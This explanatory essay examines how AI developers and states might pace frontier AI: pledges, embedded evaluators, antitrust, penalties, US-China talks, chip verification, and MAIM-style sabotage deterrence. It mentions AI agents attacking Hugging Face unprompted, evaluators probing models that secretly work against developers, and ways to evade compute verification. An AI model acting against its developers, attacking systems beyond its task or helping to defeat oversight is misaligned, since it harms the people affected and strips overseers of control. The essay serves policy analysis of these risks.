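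The delay was also small compared with how much the company had sped up. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company made no progress for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed as in 92 weeks at the old speed.

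### From a letter to a pledge

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of several frontier developers asked for a way to slow down together. The 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research.

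The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, but they did not call for one or promise anything about their own conduct. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would help in an assurance game, but much less in a prisoner's dilemma.

In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei made the more definite proposal that frontier developers give independent evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so they could watch how the developers train and test their models. He compared these evaluators to the bank supervisors who work inside large American banks. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

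He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. For instance, a model that could break into computer systems by itself might have to pass certain tests before its developer trained it further. Developers could also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Agreements with authoritarian governments would be a further step, and states would have to negotiate them.

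According to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would follow. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress should be slower than it could be. Elon Musk of the developer SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. If the others agreed on a pace and Meta stayed out, Meta would benefit from their restraint without sharing it, like Mike in the lake example.

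Others doubted the plan itself. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution thought auditors would remain under the companies' control until the companies settled and published the terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists terms that would make evaluators credible. Evaluators should control what they publish, no developer should own them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find. Without such terms, evaluators depend on the developers they are supposed to check.

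On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review their compliance. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Unlike Amodei's proposal, it brought in Meta, but the companies promised to check their own work, not to slow it. Barrett found that environmental treaties also attract members more easily when they require less of them.

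### What the companies had done by December

| Proposal | Carried out by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government support for tools to pace AI (July letter) | Officials were discussing the accord with companies, but it contains no limit on pace |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | METR had examined Anthropic; OpenAI had signed four narrower agreements |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress | None; Anthropic and OpenAI were still publishing proposals |
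| White House accord | Dates set for controls, auditors and board reviews |

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

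An evaluator's independence depends heavily on the details of its terms. Under these terms, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

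Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He noted that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. If so, it would not meet the forum's condition about other business.

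The companies that signed the accord met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they set. By the end of 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will monitor their models. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. None of these deadlines has passed yet, and the officials announced no penalty for missing one.

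Developers had made proposals about pace but had not reached an agreement. Hours after Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. Altman and Brockman did not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

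They also faced a measurement problem. OpenAI suggested starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and combining it with other tests. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from models that reason step by step. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't check them. Farmers can see whether a neighbour's gate is open, but developers that want to restrain themselves only while their rivals do still lack an agreed way to see what those rivals are doing.

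### Could the companies legally agree to slow down?

Even developers that trusted one another might not be legally free to agree on limits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a promise between competitors to restrict output. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they may weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

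A safety motive may do little to protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected that defence.

The legally safest agreement for AI developers is therefore one that doesn't set the pace of development. Companies that funded safety research together but set their own timetables would be much safer than companies that agreed to slow down, though existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Fish farmers on the lake might likewise be allowed to agree to run filters, but an agreement to raise fewer fish would look like a cartel, even if the fish were the source of the waste.

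Alexander wanted a king to enforce the farmers' pact. American AI developers already have a government above them, but at present it might punish them under antitrust law for making a pact. Private parties can also sue for three times their losses. Developers can accept embedded evaluators without an agreement with competitors, which may be partly why these have got further than shared limits.

Amodei asked for government mediation or a waiver from antitrust law. Altman thought companies could start on safety without a waiver. Gomez opposed a waiver because a few companies with similar commercial interests could then write rules for everyone else. His worry is reasonable, since an agreement that slowed the leaders could also stop smaller rivals from catching up. A public authority that approved each limit, and could withdraw its approval, would reduce that danger and also enforce the limits.

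### Laws with penalties

Some governments already punish developers, though mostly for failing to disclose risks or follow procedures. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois relies on outside audits.

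For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. New York's maximum would be about ten minutes' revenue for a first violation and about half an hour's for a later one. Suppose skipping a required safeguard would earn this developer an extra $500 million. The European fine would deter it if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum were above one in three. New York's fine would not deter it even if regulators caught every offence, unless they could count the same conduct as more than 160 violations.

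The smaller fines may still do some good, as Castellón's seem to have done. A developer that has to report a serious incident gives customers, investors and prosecutors information they can use to impose their own sanctions, even where the state's penalty is weak.

California also penalizes large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. This can make a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document and describes the goals in its newer safety roadmap as public targets rather than hard commitments. It had other reasons to be cautious, but any developer in its position would also have this legal reason.

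None of these laws sets a maximum pace for AI development, so developers could still be racing even if every one of them published an excellent framework and followed it.

### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of voluntary steps can point to the spread of safety frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted one after Anthropic published its own, and Anthropic thinks these frameworks informed the laws in California, New York and Europe. It is easier for a government to require what several companies already do. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could also teach future inspectors what to ask for.

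Amodei has also used his company's promises to argue for binding rules, so he does not seem to be offering them in place of law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control. In November he said that voluntary action would not be enough and called for authorities to be able to block unsafe models.

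But a company's promises can make a law seem less urgent even if the company sincerely wants one. The White House accord, which requires no vote in Congress, gives the government a programme of auditors and committees to point to. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments to act, but concluded in February that they largely had not. Downs found that soft environmental agreements do not reliably become stricter over time, and OpenAI's November agreements were looser than Altman's September pledge.

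So far, mostly disclosure has moved from company policy into law, and disclosure is easy for companies and does little to slow them down. The promise to pause has not become law, and Anthropic withdrew it before any government had adopted it. The record therefore supports the hopeful view for the easier kinds of restraint, but gives it little support for limits on how fast companies develop AI.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to wait 14 days. The gap between the two periods suggests how much restraint may be missing.

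## How could states enforce a limit on AI?

A law that made American developers wait before using a new model to build its successor would not bind a developer in Beijing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes international coordination the last step of its plan. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), Amodei wants to keep a slowdown from letting China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also supports limiting China's purchases of advanced chips.

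States could agree on anything from a ban on one dangerous use to a full pause.

| Possible agreement | What each side would need to check | How hard that would be |
|---|---|---|
| Ban one dangerous use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons | How commanders use software inside secret military systems | Very hard |
| Test models before release | That the tests work, and that the released model is the one tested | Partly possible |
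| Limit how fast AI can improve AI | What researchers and their chips are doing in permitted laboratories | Hard |
| Pause all large training runs | Where the chips are, and that nobody is using them for a large run | Hard, but inspectors could start at once |

Each step down the table would require governments to give up more, but would not always be harder to check. To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would have to tell permitted research from forbidden research inside a working laboratory. If a pause shut down the largest data centres, inspectors would only have to confirm that the machines were off. The ban in the first row is almost impossible to check, but it could hold anyway because few governments want software to start a nuclear war.

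### What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. China promised the same things in its own statement but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

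An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it doesn't limit what anyone builds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant using the channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

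Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

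The Chinese account was vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The United States has not explained whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

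These understandings belong to the first row of the table, and Bessent's exchange of testing methods could lead towards the second. The lower rows look much further away. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation to control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad.

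Military contacts were growing, though. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met twice in November, once about crisis communication and once about unsafe encounters. The presidents expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggested that starting with easier subjects such as farm trade could build trust. He may be right, but Downs's findings about soft agreements give reason to doubt it, since these talks have started with something softer than most treaties.

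### Where are the chips?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to developing superintelligence, though they present the views as their own. They assumed that a government trying to cheat would have plenty of money and skilled spies.

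States could start with the specialised chips used to train advanced models. Few companies can make these chips, so there are few factories to watch. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Governments could begin this immediately if they let the inspectors in. These inspections would show whether declared chips had stayed in place, but they would not reveal undeclared chips.

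Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think satellites can easily find undeclared data centres (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Scher and Thiergart are less confident. A building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and a cheat could spread its chips among ordinary-looking buildings. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings.

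Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within about 300 kilometres. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. With several servers, inspectors could at least establish which country the chip is in.

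The chip proves its identity by signing its answer with a secret digital key. A government that extracted the key could have another machine answer from the permitted place while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the method's main weakness and think chips would need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on it.

### What are the chips doing?

States that know where a chip is would still need to find out whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. One way is to account for the chip's time. Suppose states banned training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach that limit. A data centre with 10,000 such chips could reach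 it in a month.

Those 10,000 chips provide about 88 million chip-hours a year. If the owner could prove how more than 92% of those hours were used, too few would be left for a forbidden run. But if ten such data centres could split the run, each would need to hide less than 1% of its hours, and with a hundred, less than 0.1%.

Inspectors could check the owner's records by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were false and inspectors chose 100 at random to rerun, they would have an 88% chance of picking at least one false job. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak each other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

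A simpler approach would make large training runs impractical by restricting the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. If a model had a trillion adjustable numbers of two bytes each, a full update would be two terabytes and would take more than two days to send to another group of chips at 10 megabytes a second. The same connection could easily carry the text of thousands of conversations. Engineers could reduce the delay by compressing the updates or sending them less often, so the limit would make cheating slower and more expensive but wouldn't rule it out.

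| Method | What it could show | What it could miss | How ready it was in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Undeclared chips | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | A chip whose key somebody has copied | Needed more secure chips |
| Records, with some jobs repeated | Whether an owner's account of chip time is true | Work on undeclared chips | Needed a data centre both sides trust |
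| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train together | Training small enough for one group | Needed minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared work | Chips without one | One version was less than two years from testing |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Many kinds of breach, including secret projects | Projects whose staff stay silent | Had strong precedent |

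If states required testing before release, a developer could submit a safe model and release a different one, so each country would need proof that the tested and released models were the same. Existing chips may help provide this proof because they can run a program in a sealed area that neither side can read, but a determined government might break into it. Even if the sealed area were secure, the tests could still miss dangerous abilities.

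Scher and Thiergart concluded that states could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, but that most of the methods they described needed years of work. Inspectors could make up for a lot of the missing technology if governments gave them enough access. Verification is therefore largely a political problem, because a government that won't let foreign inspectors into its laboratories can't rely on better chips to replace them soon.

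### What would a cheat gain by moving first?

Even if inspectors can't stop a breach, discovering it early can shorten the cheat's lead. Suppose a decisive training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, and two rivals each have that many. If one breaks a pause and the other starts its own run as soon as it notices, the second can finish about a day behind if it notices the next day, but two months behind if it takes two months to notice.

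Two months could matter a great deal if AI were improving AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small lead might grow into a much larger one, because the leader would have better AI doing its research. A cheater that improved its systems by 20% a month while its rival stood still would be 44% ahead after two months. If better systems also raised the rate of improvement, the rival might never catch up by working at the same pace.

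Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", the secure processors in the table, partly to deal with this kind of cheating. The processor sits next to an AI chip and can save copies of the chip's memory, compare its work with what the owner declared, or control which other chips it communicates with. It keeps the owner's secrets inside, and if anyone tampers with the enclosure, it can destroy the chip.

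Like the locks on the fish farmers' filters, locks on chips change what a state can do after it decides to cheat. With ordinary chips, it could expel the inspectors and start training the same afternoon, but with locked chips it would first have to break the locks or obtain 100,000 other chips. If that took 18 months, its rivals would have 18 months to respond, provided they noticed it looking for replacements.

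Both sides would have to trust the lock. If American engineers designed it, Chinese officials would want to be sure the United States had not kept a way to unlock its own chips or disable China's. Chips already in use would also need locks. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one version to these chips, but only after inspectors had found them.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a voluntary moratorium, writing that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They argue that armies want some of the abilities that make advanced AI dangerous, and that if the two sides couldn't check on each other, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

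Hendrycks and colleagues propose an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It relies on a threat that they think already exists. If one state tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, they argue, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished, because the state might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI against them. Expecting this, no state would try.

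The threatened attacks increase in severity. A rival would begin by spying on a project and could then sabotage it quietly, for instance by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data. If that failed, the rival could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. At the extreme, a rival could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

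A government could try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies and hackers could still reach the machines, and a rival could attack during construction.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would enforce a limit themselves by sabotaging rivals' AI projects that broke it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM needs no long treaty negotiations, but they also want each side to state which provocations would lead to which attacks, agree not to bury data centres, and accept inspections. They suggest that states might eventually share off-switches. With these arrangements, MAIM would be a treaty in most respects.

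Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium because states would lack the information it needs, but the threat of sabotage would also depend on much of that information. Spies can collect some of it without permission, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat would give states the leverage to demand the rest. This is reasonable, because a state that let inspectors in could protect its ordinary data centres from attack.

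### How reliable would the threat have to be?

In the earlier example, a 1 in 500 chance of nuclear war was enough to deter a state tempted by conquest. A state whose AI project fails loses much less than it would in a nuclear war.

Suppose a successful bid for dominance would be worth 100 to a government, and that it would lose 10 if sabotage ruined the project. It should go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. If its rival also threatened enough other targets to raise the loss to 900, a 10% chance would be enough to deter it. But the wider threat is more dangerous to carry out, so the government may doubt that its rival would do it. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would value winning less, so a less reliable threat would deter it.

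Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a precedent, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. To keep a rival from ever building superintelligence, a state might have to sabotage its projects repeatedly, even as the rival learned from each attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but there is little public evidence of this. American companies have openly tried to build superintelligence for years, and according to Bessent, China is responding by building up its own chip industry. Covert sabotage might leave no visible trace, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that China hasn't attempted any. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, and place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who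 consider them most likely.

Their historical examples are mixed too. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both countries built the bomb. States have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that a nuclear power might destroy a weaker country's AI project but hesitate to bomb another nuclear power's.

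Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their models from theft, since terrorists could use a stolen model to make weapons. But the same protection would make sabotage harder, and their strategy depends on sabotage. Governments can hack better than terrorist groups can, so an intermediate level of security might keep out terrorists but not spies. That balance would be hard to maintain on purpose, and no company wants to tell its customers that it has left its systems open to foreign spies.

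### False alarms and early strikes

In nuclear deterrence, the forbidden act is fairly clear, because little else looks like a missile launch. AI development has no equally distinct event. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with no human help, and they distinguish it from research in which AI assists people. Companies are moving gradually from assisted research toward recursion as they hand over one task after another. A rival might not know whether a laboratory had reached recursion, and the laboratory's own staff might disagree about it.

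Even a good intelligence service would raise false alarms, because most large AI projects would be harmless. Suppose it watched 50 projects, one of which was a real bid for dominance. If it recognised a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly suspected 5% of the others, nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would mostly hit ordinary businesses, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late to stop a real bid.

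These errors are less serious because a state can choose from a range of attacks. A mistaken cyberattack on a training run might waste a few weeks of work, and the saboteur could escalate if the evidence became stronger. Inspections would also help a state prove that its data centres were serving customers. But quiet attacks are hard to trace, and a government could blame the wrong country for one or mistake an accident for sabotage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without any government telling them to. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

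MAIM could also give a government a reason to attack early, because a project is easiest to sabotage before it produces an AI that can defend its own computers. Like the declining power in the commitment problem, a state that expects to lose the ability to stop its rival may prefer to act while it still can. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to work in secret or finish faster. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the temptation to act "before their window closes". They propose keeping both sides vulnerable, but neither side can easily promise not to let its AI improve its defences.

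They think the standoff could give states time, and a reason, to develop inspections, and they do not expect it to last for decades. So MAIM makes most sense as a way to reach a verified agreement, and the sooner states reach one, the less the risks of false alarms and early strikes matter.

### A treaty with force behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a treaty much stricter than any of this. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They would gather powerful chips in monitored places, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best 2024 chips anywhere else. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods. If a country outside the treaty built a forbidden data centre and would not stop,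 members would have to be ready to destroy the data centre, even if that country threatened to respond with nuclear weapons.

The treaty would improve on MAIM by having states agree on the rule before anyone broke it. A country could count its own chips and know whether it was safe from attack. The rule would also bind the enforcers, so an attack would be less likely to look like a grab for dominance.

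But the threat of force would be credible only to the extent that the enforcers feared the technology. A government might risk nuclear war to prevent superintelligence if it expected the technology to kill its citizens, but not if it considered this very unlikely, even if it had signed the treaty. In the race models, the least worried country determined whether an agreement needed penalties. Whether anyone would impose them depends on how worried the enforcers are, and leaders who want to lead in AI are unlikely to do so.

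Force would also work better against some countries than others. If the United States and China both wanted the treaty, they could put great pressure on almost any other state, as the coalition did on Iraq in 1991. But neither could safely bomb the other, so between them the treaty would depend on each side's wish to keep the other in it, the threat of sabotage, and whatever fear of superintelligence they shared.

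Members could use milder penalties first. They could stop selling new chips to a country that broke the rules, which would punish only that country and cost the others only some sales. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar penalty for buyers who smuggle chips. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and a penalty that China suffers anyway gives it little reason to comply. To use chips as a reward, Washington would have to offer to sell China more of them in return for accepting inspections. Amodei and the Trump administration both want tighter restrictions, which makes that offer unlikely for now.

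### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest propose reducing the motive for preventive war. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would try to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They call this use of AI "trampling". They do not ask the United States to stop building AI, and they present restraint as one option to weigh against others.

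A rival might not need complete reassurance. Suppose it regards being trampled as a loss of 100, and a preventive war that would remove the danger as a loss of 30. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain the power to trample it, the United States has to persuade the rival that the chance of using that power is below 30%.

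However, the rival might think there is only a 60% chance that any AI could give such power, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so. The overall chance of the United States getting the power is then 36%, and it would only have to persuade the rival that it was less than 83% likely to use it. Patell and Guest add that the rival may expect to catch up eventually, so the reassurance wouldn't have to last forever.

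They see two reasons why a promise might fail. The first is that it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A president who broke a public promise might normally lose votes at home and trust abroad. But voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries cannot punish a state that has defeated them all. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it.

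The second reason is that the people in power change, and so do their aims. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said in early December that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime, but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times describes this as part of a more measured approach to China. Even if he was sincere, whoever holds his job in ten years may have different aims.

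Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. Their list also includes writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and using hardware to keep models from gaining certain abilities. Restraint of this kind still needs verification as much as a treaty does, because Chinese officials would want to know that the United States had not trained a second model without those rules.

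States have given up a military advantage before to make a rival feel safer. Patell and Guest point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model for MAIM, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could attack without fear of retaliation. The treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush, who thought it belonged to the Cold War, withdrew the United States from it in 2002.

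Restraint also does nothing about one of the two reasons for sabotage, the fear that American developers would lose control of their AI. A rival that completely trusted American promises about how the AI would be used might still have this fear, because those promises wouldn't help if the AI stopped following instructions. To reduce that danger, the rival would want limits on development itself.

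### Will a limit become harder to enforce?

The methods for tracking AI depend on its needing large numbers of chips from a few factories, which may change. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow eight chips outside monitored sites. At 400 trillion operations a second each, those chips would need about a century to perform 10²⁵ operations. But if better AI methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, then after four years eight chips could get that result in about 15 months, and the limit would be too loose. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict research as well as chips, although sharing ideas is far easier than smuggling hardware.

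Training across many sites makes monitoring harder in another way, because inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart also list advances in AI as a difficulty. A highly capable AI could help a government hide a project or break a chip's security.

American policy may also be speeding up one of these changes. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to watch a second set of factories, and the United States will no longer be able to threaten China's supply of chips.

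Other trends favour enforcement. If the number of chips in the world doubles every year, chips made before a treaty will be only an eighth of the total three years later, so locks on new chips would soon cover most of the world's capacity. However, better methods would make each older chip more useful to a cheat. AI could also help inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI trusted by both sides could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, which no human inspector could do without learning secrets.

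Governments may also become more willing to act as accidents accumulate. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei to favour slowing down, and another attack could persuade a president. But governments would still have to develop secure chips and a data centre that both countries trusted. Scher and Thiergart argue that this work has to start early because it takes years. A government could pay for it now, before deciding whether it wants a treaty. If it waited for a disaster, it would have to rely on what already existed, mainly inspectors, cameras and people willing to talk.
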